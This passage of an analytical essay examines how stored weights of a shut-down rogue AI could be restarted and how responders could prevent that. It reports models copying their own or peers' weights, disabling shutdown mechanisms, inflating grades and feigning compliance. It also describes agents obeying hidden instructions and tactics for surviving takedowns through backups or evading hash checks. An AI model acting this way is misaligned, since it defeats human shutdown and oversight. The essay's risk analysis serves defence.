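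An altered or compressed copy has a different hash, but comparing the weights can still identify it. Cosine similarity, a common measure, treats each model's weights as one long list and gives a value of 1 if the two lists are proportional. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly but has very little effect on the similarity. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* found two models under different names whose weights were identical bit for bit, and another pair with a similarity of 0.99999. The platform or the developer would need a reference copy to check for a rogue AI this way, which is a reason to keep one under guard. A skilled uploader could still get past a simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the order of the list without affecting the output. Better comparisons can account for reordering, but they take more work.

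The platform would also have to check every upload, because many have no usable record of which model they came from. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for 6.3% of the repositories it studied. Most of these were repackaged models with invented names.

A model descended from a rogue AI is harder to recognise than a direct copy. Hobbyists often train a downloaded model further on their own data, or merge it with another by averaging the two sets of weights. 10a Labs counted 547 merges that involved models that don't refuse requests. After three such steps, someone may be using a model that is partly a rogue AI, under a name that refers only to the last step.

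Running a modified copy restarts the rogue AI only if the dangerous behaviour survived. Further training or merging might remove that behaviour, leaving an ordinary model, or might only hide it. The model in The Decoder's account seemed fine in conversation after corrective training but still misbehaved when programming. A hobbyist who had trained it further on friendly dialogue would have had no reason to suspect this.

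People who alter a model often leave many of its tensors (tables of numbers) unchanged, so its ancestry often remains partly visible in the weights. In the Gemma analysis, four further-trained versions had 294 tensors in common, and another model shared 381 with obliteratus. A platform could search new uploads for tensors that match a rogue AI's. This would miss a model trained from scratch on the rogue AI's answers, which would contain none of the original numbers. Only tests of behaviour would help there, and they should include programming and other work with tools. The audit that Treutlein and colleagues describe is a reasonable starting point, although the models it caught were not trying to hide.

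In the last case, someone unknowingly runs a rogue AI from an old backup. Suppose a start-up kept a copy of the weights and went bankrupt, and eight years later another company buys its servers. A new administrator restores the backups to see what they contain and finds a folder with a model, its configuration and its tokenizer. The administrator loads the model, gets sensible answers, and decides it would make a good free assistant for the office. Nobody has done anything unusual, and by then the hardware needed to run the model may also be much cheaper.

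A hash check suits this case. Whoever stored the backup had no reason to disguise it, so the files are probably unaltered, and backup software could compare their hashes with the list during the restore. This will work only if somebody still maintains the list eight years later and the backup software still uses it. The administrator should also restore old disks to a machine without a network connection, and look for scheduled jobs before starting anything, in case the backup contains a self-starting package. A label on the disk would help too, if the person who wrote it knew what the file was.

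## AI systems that could restart stored copies

By late 2026, the administrator who restores an old backup could easily be an AI agent. It might find the folder, install the software and start the model within an hour, without anyone reading its log. Other AI systems might restart a rogue AI deliberately, for their own ends or to save it. Air and colleagues distinguish whether a system can set up a working copy from whether it would try. There is now good evidence that AI systems can do it, but the evidence on whether they would try comes mostly from artificial test scenarios and is harder to interpret.

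### Ability on ordinary servers

Some AI systems could already set up working copies of themselves in 2025 if they had access to the target machine. Air and colleagues cite a study from that year in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 70% of runs. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models that year, separately measuring their ability to obtain resources, get hold of weights, set up a copy on new hardware and keep it running. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

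In the Palisade experiment of May 2026, which had more than 1,000 runs, the agents first had to break into a target server. The Claude and GPT models then installed a Qwen model from a file instead of copying themselves, so their runs are a better test of restarting than of self-copying. Breaking in matters less for restarting, since an AI that finds a stored copy may already control a suitable machine. The last column of the table therefore counts only the runs in which the agent had gained full control of the server.

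| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Got the installed model to answer | Success once in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
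| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 28 | 16 | 57% |

The Claude models got into the server almost every time from the start. Their improvement over nine months came entirely from the later steps, which are the ones a restart requires. OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never got a copy to answer, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got one to answer in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than an older Qwen model more than four times its size.

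The 122-billion-parameter model's 30% success rate probably understates what it could do. The researchers had it hand the installation over to a second agent, but in half of the runs in which it controlled the server, it never launched that agent. When it did launch the agent, 9 of 15 installations worked. Better scaffolding might prevent many of these failures without changing the weights.

A forgotten disk could be harder to work with than the Palisade files, which were complete, unencrypted and matched to software the agents could download. But installation took only 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with a 2024 median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that failed several times could still finish long before anyone noticed.

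Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a similar system built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, a prototype virus that runs AI models on the GPUs of the computers it infects. Meanwhile, developers have relaxed their safety policies on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that doesn't delay releases.

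### Ability on cheap devices

The Palisade experiment used data-centre GPUs, which are scarce and have owners who watch them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of device tested.

The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, Nolan reports. The boxes cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. A 5-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would need at least 625 of these boxes just to hold its weights, at a cost of about $34,000. Nobody has shown that this would work, and it would probably be too slow to be useful. Cheap devices therefore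 make it easier to restart small models but do little to help restart a frontier model.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI "worm" (a program that copies itself between machines) on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July attack, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

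Small models did better at the set-up task when earlier copies had left them notes. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A stored copy with its notes could therefore be considerably more dangerous than the same weights alone. Even if the notes contained no working passwords or money, they would record what had gone wrong before.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, published in November 2026, found a similar gap between large and small models in a different task. The researchers asked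 models to write a "genome" that could replicate and whose offspring could replicate too. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models run locally did. Since this task did not involve installing weights, the result is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's forecast.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He added that even then, the experiment had failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed.

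The missing login seriously limits the eight-machine result, which doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could get into real household devices. Anthropic calls these evaluations simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that they left out some security steps. The forecast has the same weakness because it predicts when small models will match GLM-5.2 on this easier task. Palisade's agents did have to break in, though the researchers had made that easy.

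The explicit instruction matters less, because although the experiment gives no evidence that an AI would choose to spread, the instruction doesn't weaken the evidence that one could. The launching software would be a bigger problem if it started every copy and not just the first, because the worm would then have needed help at each step. Nolan's account of the objection doesn't make clear whether the software started every copy.

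Kurtzer's objections hardly affect the results for the TV boxes or the eight types of device, since those tests checked only whether a model could run on the hardware. The objections also don't explain the improvement from notes, since the later copies had no easier access than the first generation. Kurtzer is right that no small model spread from one household device to another, but for stored copies the hardware tests matter more than the spreading, because an AI needs somewhere to run a stored copy in order to restart it.

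### Why start a stored copy at all

An AI that can access its own weights can usually copy itself, and it can give the new copy all its current notes. A stored copy is attractive only if it offers something more, such as a quick way to recover from losses.

Suppose a rogue AI is running on twenty servers and a shutdown stops nineteen of them. The surviving copy could send its weights to a new machine, which might take a few hours. If a stored copy were already on a disk beside suitable accelerators, the surviving copy could skip that transfer and send only its notes. It would also have a spare if its own files were damaged. Stored copies would speed up the recovery, but the surviving copy could probably recover without them.

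An AI may try to recover from losses even if it doesn't value its own survival. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory told agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down the copies that provided it. Nobody told the agents to replicate. Fourteen of the 21 model configurations launched at least one new copy in at least half of their runs. Only seven ever set up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down, and they did so in 10 to 70% of their runs. The others mostly kept adding copies where the process was removing them. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably set up a separate deployment more often.

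Another running system could also restart a stored copy. Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. In January 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again, as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes. It came back in November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot, a separate network that was still running, began to install a new version of it. A takedown can therefore fail because of a network that the police had not targeted. However, people controlled both networks and presumably arranged this between them, so the case isn't evidence that one program will choose to rescue another.

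An AI system might also start a stored copy of itself because it expects the copy to share its goals. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a proposal for making AI agents legally accountable, argues that copies of a model can have different goals, because an agent's goals depend on its instructions and accumulated memories as well as its training. Two copies working for rival companies, for example, will work against each other. A copy restarted without its memories may therefore have different goals from the copy that started it.

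Arbel and colleagues argue that any AI with goals needs resources, especially computing power, so it has reason to be careful about who it shares them with. They propose companies that humans own and AI systems run. They expect an AI manager to give real control only to systems it is sure share its goals, and to test and audit them regularly. A rogue AI with two dozen stolen accelerators would have the same reason to be careful, because if it starts a copy with different goals, that copy might take the accelerators for its own projects. It would be safer for the AI to copy itself with its current notes. An unrelated AI would have even less reason to trust a stored rogue AI.

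On this view, an AI with a goal can use any capable system that works towards that goal, including a copy of itself, without caring about its copies as such. An AI that wanted its own process to continue would gain nothing directly from a copy on another machine, though the copy might help to protect that process.

The argument makes restarts by AI systems less likely but does not rule them out, because it assumes an AI that thinks carefully about what it stands to lose. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to make mistakes, and rely on badly run companies to fail over time. This can produce cautious managers in the long run, but it would not prevent a single careless AI from restarting something dangerous in the meantime.

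A stored model might also have abilities that the running AI lacks. For example, a 27-billion-parameter agent on a single rented GPU might find the weights of a frontier model and try to run them to get help with a problem it couldn't solve. But it would need far more hardware, and it could hardly check the goals of a much more capable system. Like a criminal, the agent would have a good reason to do this mainly if commercial models refused the work.

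### Models that protect other models

AI systems might also restart a stored model for its own sake, as human sympathizers might. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one model could save another from shutdown or deletion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes went against their instructions in order to protect another model.

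The scenarios resemble office work. In one, the model under test grades another AI agent's answers, and a low score means the agent will be shut down. In another, its instructions are to move files off a server that is about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights date from 2024, so obeying means leaving them behind. Some models inflated the grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server.

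Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The researchers only told the models how they had worked with the other agent in the past. The models sometimes protected uncooperative agents, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. The researchers suggested that the models may be imitating human behaviour in their training data. Another Fortune article (2026) quotes them as considering two possible explanations, a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

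*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, replaced the AI agent in the grading scenarios with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they did the AI. This result fits a general reluctance to cause harm much better than a special loyalty to other AI systems.

The replication, which used five of the original models, also confirmed the basic finding in most of the scenarios it repeated. Its 50 runs per condition were enough to confirm that models protect cooperative agents more, but not to measure how much more. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's group reran Gemini with their own unchanged set-up and also got numbers that differed from their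 published ones. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something behind the interface. If so, a measured rate may become outdated within months even though the model's name stays the same.

Peer preservation also has no simple relationship with a model's capability. Within one family of Qwen models, the smaller ones generally showed more of it than the larger ones. Longer reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In a small model called OLMo, later training reduced the rate of weight copying from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the model pretended to comply more often, and the combined rate hardly changed. A test that measured only weight copying would have overstated the training's effect.

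The models don't seem to have misunderstood their instructions. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 runs that broke the rules, the model's written reasoning recognised the conflict and gave a justification. But another language model classified the runs, and one reader objected that the results were hard to interpret without the transcripts.

Ordinary caution could also explain the results in the file scenarios. A careful human employee might hesitate to delete the only copy of something expensive, whatever the instructions said, and put it somewhere safe first. The control with the human employee can't test this because it covers only the grading. It also can't be extended to the file scenarios, since a person can't be moved to another server. A better control would replace the weights with another large, irreplaceable file, such as years of scientific data.

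These scenarios are more relevant to how stored copies might survive than to whether a model would start one, which none of them tests. A company that tells an AI agent to delete a rogue AI's weights from its servers should check that the agent has done so. Keeping a file is a much smaller step than finding accelerators and running the model. A general reluctance to cause harm might even discourage a restart, since a model that cares about a colleague's job might also care about the people a rogue AI had attacked.

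Results from experiments on self-preservation are similarly mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without such triggers, the rate was 0.5%. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the success rate of models told to try rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These findings concern earlier models, but they suggest that an AI's behavior depends heavily on its situation. An AI agent with a stored rogue model on its disk and no particular reason to run it would probably leave it alone.

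### Agents that follow a task or a note

However, it is easy to give an agent a reason to restart a stored model. In the Palisade experiment, Claude and GPT agents installed and started another model's weights because the prompt told them to. An administrator might cause a restart in the same way by asking an agent to get everything on an old server working again. The agent would find a model and a script to launch it, and would run the script as part of the job.

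Refusals would offer little protection. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the Palisade runs and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 10%, but those runs involved breaking into a server, and starting a model on a company's own machine doesn't. Even when the task included a break-in, refusals were inconsistent. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Refusal rates also depended on how the researchers described the task.

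An instruction could also come from a note that the agent finds. The Shanghai researchers tested how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, such as orders to send out private data. The rate ranged from 3% for MiniMax-M2.1 to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. A note beside a weight file, explaining how to start the model and why it is needed, would look far less suspicious, because software developers often leave such notes and a good agent is supposed to read them.

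The rogue AI itself, a sympathizer, or an engineer who documented the system years before anyone knew it was dangerous could have written the note. If a company had an agent that automatically read every disk the company received and followed the instructions on it, the weights, the note and that agent would together be enough to restart the AI without a person having to start it.

This kind of restart is easier to prevent than most, because the agent isn't trying to revive anything in particular. Its operator could have the scaffolding check the hash of any model file against a list of approved models before the agent can load it. This would also block altered copies, which a list of banned files would miss. The check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, although an agent with administrator access might be able to turn it off, as OpenAI's agents showed with other controls in July.

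### Personas and agents made of text

A rogue AI might also return in some form without its original weights. In an April 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether a persona could direct the training of another model to take on its character. They first trained a version of GPT-4o that readily adopted an "awakened" persona of the kind that spread on Reddit in 2025. The persona then described what a successor should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the description into a plan and played the user in 50 new conversations with the persona. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those conversations alone.

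As a test of whether the persona had carried over, each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, without being told to play the persona. The score was the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six descriptions. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the new copy scored +1.38, higher than the +0.88 of the model that had directed the training. The same 50 conversations had much less effect on Llama 3.3, a model from another company, raising its score only from +0.25 to +0.42.

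In a second test, the persona saw two answers, its own and a copy's, and had to pick its own. When both models had the same text telling them to act as the persona, it chose correctly 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against the trained Llama, which is about what guessing would give with 50 questions. Without that text, it could tell its own answers from the new GPT-4o's 98% of the time, so much of the resemblance came from the text rather than the new weights. The researchers also ran the training and gave the persona a capable helper.

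The experiment shows that part of an AI's character can move to other weights, and that an AI can help choose what moves. It does not show that abilities can move too, and 50 conversations about identity would be very unlikely to teach a small model to hack as well as a frontier model. A rogue AI that was dangerous because of its skills would need a host model that already had similar skills. If an open-weight model had those skills, destroying every copy of the original weights would not prevent the AI from returning this way, but a person or a running AI would still have to do the training.

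Agents like Automaton don't need weights of their own. *Personality Self-Replicators* mainly discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, a free scaffolding program. About 50 kilobytes of text make each one distinct, and a one-terabyte weight file is 20 million times as large. In the essay's example, an agent uses its owner's account to rent a small server, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files over and starts the new instance while the owner is asleep. Current models can do all of this, and some hosting companies offer free servers.

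Such an agent is easy to copy but depends on others to keep running. Its model provider can refuse its requests, its hosting company can close the server, and a payment company can cut off its money. The essay considers these agents much less dangerous than AI systems that copy their own weights, partly because it assumes that only very advanced models could do that. Two months after the essay appeared, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself between Palisade's machines, which makes that assumption doubtful even though the conditions were artificial.

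An agent made of text depends on a provider that could cut it off, so it could have a stronger reason to start a stored model than an AI that already has its own weights. Running a stored model would end that dependence, but the agent would have to find and pay for the hardware. It wouldn't need a rogue AI's weights, though, unless the rogue AI could do something that a free open-weight model couldn't.

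## How much danger remains when nothing is running

Most of the people and AI systems that might restart a rogue AI have only a weak reason to choose it, and many lack the means to run it. This suggests that stored copies matter little once every running copy has stopped. The argument has five premises:

1. Stored weights do nothing until a person or a running program loads them.
2. After a complete shutdown, no copy of the rogue AI is left running to load them.
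3. Few people would load them.
4. Those few people could get an equally capable model elsewhere.
5. If someone restarts a copy anyway, others can stop it before it spreads.

The argument can hold despite some exceptions, because each premise only has to make a comeback less likely. The size of the exceptions depends mostly on who has the copies and how long ago the shutdown was.

### Knowing that the shutdown is complete

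The first premise is true of inert copies by definition. A self-starting package is an objection to the second premise, not the first, because if its scheduled job survived, the shutdown was incomplete.

The second premise is hard to confirm. A strong AI system runs across many computers and cannot be shut off at a single point, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes. If a rogue AI is running as 1,000 copies and responders have an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each one, they have only a 37% chance of stopping them all.

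They may also believe that they have finished when they haven't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of AI agents that an organisation thinks it has decommissioned, but which go on using resources and taking actions that nobody oversees. Even a developer in full control of a system can slip up. Microsoft switched off Tay, an experimental chatbot, 16 hours after its release in 2016, because Twitter users had learned to make it produce offensive messages. A week later the company accidentally turned it back on, according to Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*

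Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to a rogue AI into two stages. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralization then removes the threat, which has to happen before anyone lifts the containment. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant clones on scattered devices, or restart itself when the containment is relaxed. Copies on disk can remain usable for years, far longer than a country can keep its networks or power off.

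The second premise is therefore true after a complete shutdown, but nobody can be sure that a shutdown is complete. Months without signs of activity are fairly good evidence, since running copies use electricity, send traffic and have to pay for their servers. This evidence is weaker if the AI might have left a small, inexpensive program waiting until a set date to act.

### Few restarters, and the other models they could use

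The third premise is probably true and gives good reason to expect few restarts, but it doesn't rule them out, because one person is enough to restart a copy. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* argues that a capable AI could persuade a curious hobbyist to run its code again after a shutdown, or convince an administrator that it was safe to keep online. The AI would have to persuade them while it was still running. It could also send them its weights, which would make people willing to run it far more common among those holding copies than among the public. The premise also leaves out people and AI agents who would restart a copy by accident.

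The fourth premise concerns what the file adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to newly published models, stating that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already easy to get elsewhere. This seems right for most criminals and companies, but not for a sympathizer attached to one particular AI, and perhaps not for anyone in the first months after a shutdown.

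Another caution in the framework is that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later. This is the most serious objection to the fourth premise, because a stored model can become more capable as people learn how to get more out of it, even though its weights don't change.

### How old weights gain new abilities

Meta released Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024. At the time, nobody outside a few companies knew how to make a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington published *s1*, which showed that a model could learn to do this from just 1,000 worked examples. A Google model generated the reasoning in those examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026)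 estimates would cost a few tens of dollars.

*s1* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, not Llama. The computing time for such training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same examples would take about 90 GPU-hours on Llama 3 405B. That is about $400 at the $4.50 an hour Nebius was asking for an H100 in November. Memory is a bigger obstacle than money. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the job would require more than 80 H100s at once, though only for an hour or so.

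In August 2025, the company Nous Research released Hermes 4, a family of reasoning models whose largest member is built on Llama 3 405B. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) calls the models comparable to frontier systems. They took much more training than *s1* did, so $400 is closer to the minimum cost than to the cost of a serious effort. But anyone who had kept the Llama file since July 2024 now had the starting point for a model that nobody could have built when the file was released.

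How far such gains can go depends on what the training does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, in which training makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, from creation, in which training extends what the model can do at all. A higher test score could result from either. If it results from elicitation, the ability was already in the weights at the time of the shutdown, and investigators' tests would have missed it. Whoever guards a rogue AI's weights should therefore retest them as methods improve, even if an old evaluation found them harmless.

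However, the same methods improve every other model too. By the time *s1* appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was much cheaper to run than Llama 3 405B, so few people needed to upgrade the older model. Further training can make a stored rogue AI more dangerous than it was at shutdown, but the AI will rarely surpass the newest open-weight models, which start from stronger weights.

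The fourth premise therefore holds for people who want a tool, as long as others keep publishing strong open-weight models. But a government might well restrict such models after a disaster with a rogue AI. If the restrictions worked, a stored copy with some further training could become the most capable model a criminal could get.

### Stopping a restarted copy early

A restarted copy begins on one person's hardware, and if the AI is notorious, defenders already know its methods. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had withstood attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings, and that they couldn't operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. But it also found that the length of the tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the Palisade experiment, published three months after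 the report, a small model copied itself across three borders. That was also in a laboratory setting, but the February findings can't be relied on to support the fifth premise for decades to come.

The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see the copy when it is easiest to stop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Barnett writes that if someone releases a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. Whoever restarted the copy could still switch it off, but may not want to or may not notice that anything is wrong.

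A restarted copy is therefore likely to be stopped early if the restarter is cautious, or rents machines from a company that watches for unusual activity. Otherwise, stopping it early depends on the copy making a visible mistake. Defenders benefit from a long delay in one respect, since a ten-year-old model would face software without the flaws it knew about, and newer AI systems would be looking for it. The restarter could partly offset this by training the model further and giving it better scaffolding.

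### A model of the yearly risk

A simple model can combine the number of holders, their willingness and a copy's prospects once it is running. The yearly rate of re-establishment is

holders × yearly chance that a holder restarts the copy × chance that a restart re-establishes.

If re-establishments are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of none over T years is exp(−rate × T), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rate × T).

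Suppose there are 1,000 holders, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of restarting the copy, and 1% of restarts lead to re-establishment. On average, that gives one restart a year and one re-establishment a century. The chance of at least one re-establishment over 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Only the number of holders varies in the table.

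| Holders | Restarts per year | Re-establishments per year | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

Stored copies are a minor concern if there are only ten holders, but with 100,000, a comeback within a few years is close to certain on these assumptions. A public leak of a famous model could easily produce that many. The argument that stored copies matter little therefore holds only if there are few holders, and investigators may never find out how many there are.

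The rate would not stay constant. If cheaper hardware doubled it every ten years, starting from 0.01, the chance over 30 years would be 50%. If people lost interest and it halved every ten years, the chance would be 16%. Uncertainty about the inputs matters even more. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 might use 0.01 as a middle value and get 26%. But the chance is 3% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one, which averages to 49%.

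A re-establishment isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since responders might shut the AI down a second time.

The model also doesn't show who the restarters are. In the example, all 1,000 holders are slightly willing, and together they restart the AI about once a year. If 999 of them would never do it but one devoted sympathizer tried about once a year, the total would still be about one restart a year, and the chance over 30 years would still be 26%.

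These two situations call for different responses. If the government asks holders to delete their files and 90% of the slightly willing ones comply, the yearly rate drops to 0.001 and the 30-year chance to 3%. In the second situation the request would achieve almost nothing, because the devoted sympathizer would ignore it. Finding that one person would remove nearly all of the risk, whereas arresting one of the 1,000 slightly willing holders would reduce it by a thousandth. Investigators who don't know which situation they are in should send out a general request and also look for people who were close to the AI. The sympathizer is also more dangerous than the other holders because someone who tries every year learns from each failure.

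### What the same people would do with another model

Some people who restart a rogue AI would otherwise have run something equally risky. Suppose nine out of ten restarters would have run an open-weight model in the same way, with the same 1% chance that it would escape their control. Then 0.009 of the 0.01 re-establishments a year would only replace escapes by open-weight models. The stored copies would add only 0.001 a year, or about a 3% chance over 30 years.

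The subtraction matters much less if the rogue AI is better at escaping than the substitute models. If the substitutes had only a 0.2% chance of escaping, they would account for 0.0018 a year. The stored copies would then add 0.0082 a year, or a 22% chance over 30 years. A model that has already escaped once is probably better at it than most open-weight models of its time, though perhaps not than those released ten years later.

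This calculation is the right one for deciding how much effort to spend on destroying the files, but it doesn't show that the world is safe. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, concluded that releasing them added little risk. It also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could each add very little and together push open-weight models to a dangerous level. In the first example, destroying every stored copy would prevent only a tenth of the re-establishments, and the rest would still happen with different models.

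### Why a running population makes stored copies into backups

The model assumes that nothing is running. A comparison of four cases shows that whether this is true matters more than any of the model's inputs.

| | Some holders are willing | No holder is willing |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue copies still running | The AI and its helpers can both start stored copies | The AI can start stored copies itself, and can recruit helpers |
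| Nothing running | Restarts depend on the willing holders, as in the model | Restarts can come only from accidents or from other AI systems |

A stored copy is about as harmless as it can be when nothing is running and nobody is willing to run it. An accident like Tay's could still start the model, or an AI agent could start it while repairing an old server. If some holders are willing to run it, the danger grows with their number, and responders have months or years to find them. The five-premise argument applies to both cases.

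While rogue copies are running, the argument fails at its second premise. The AI doesn't have to wait for one of 1,000 holders to make the rare decision to start a copy, because within hours it can start any stored copy it can reach. If no one were willing to help, that wouldn't last either, because the AI could look for people who would.

While some copies are running, stored copies serve as backups that make the population harder to wipe out. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and responders can stop half of them every two days. If the AI has to find hardware and transfer its weights each time, it might double its numbers every three days. After six days, 500 copies would be left, and the population would be shrinking. If the AI has already placed backups on suitable machines, it might double every day. With responders stopping copies at the same rate, there would be 8,000 after six days,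 provided that the AI had enough backups and hardware.

Running copies can also replace the backups that responders delete, so deleting files during the emergency only buys time, except where a file sits next to hardware that the AI could use immediately. After the last running copy has stopped, a deleted file is replaced only if someone who holds another copy chooses to duplicate it. It makes sense to concentrate on the running copies first and search for files afterwards.

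### Files, people, hardware and running systems

Responders can reduce any of the three numbers in the model. Deleting files reduces the number of holders. Deterring people who might run the files, persuading them not to, or controlling hardware reduces the chance of a restart. Defences against running systems reduce the chance that a restarted AI re-establishes itself. The model multiplies the three numbers, so halving any one of them has the same effect, and the best reduction to pursue is the easiest one.

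Deleting files works best in the first days, before many people have copies. Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 500 would lower the 30-year chance of a restart only from 26% to 14%, but stopping the spread at ten holders would keep it at 0.3%. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group has the weights, though they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies. Even the developer may not be able to prove that it has deleted everything, because training a frontier model leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints.

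Hardware controls don't require anyone to find the files. Barnett recommends that new AI chips report their location through a mechanism that owners can't switch off, and that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that the chips run only approved models.

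Whether monitoring large groups of accelerators can work depends on the size of the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which just fits on a server with eight H200s. If governments monitored only groups of 16 or more accelerators, anyone with such a server could run one of these models unobserved. A 5-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs at least 18 H200s, so for now it would require a monitored group. But the limit would become less effective over time, because each generation of accelerators tends to have more memory while the stored file stays the same size.

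Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly never to train such models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting frontier AI development, but the point about unmonitored hardware doesn't depend on that position. Barnett does set a very high standard by asking whether governments could prevent everyone from running the model. In the probability model, a measure that stops half of all restarts is worth having even if it can never stop the rest.

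Defences against running systems work no matter who restarts the AI, even if it is an AI agent that no law or appeal would deter. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers that would cut systems off quickly and allow an easy reset, and argues that governments and companies could install them now with little political difficulty. But these are mainly intended for accidents. For an AI that adapts to each measure, Gruetzemacher proposes deliberate escalation, up to shutting down power grids in the worst case. A strong reason to put defences against running systems first is that they would also help against rogue AIs that come from other weights, which guarding one set of files would not.

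### What the law says about having or running the weights

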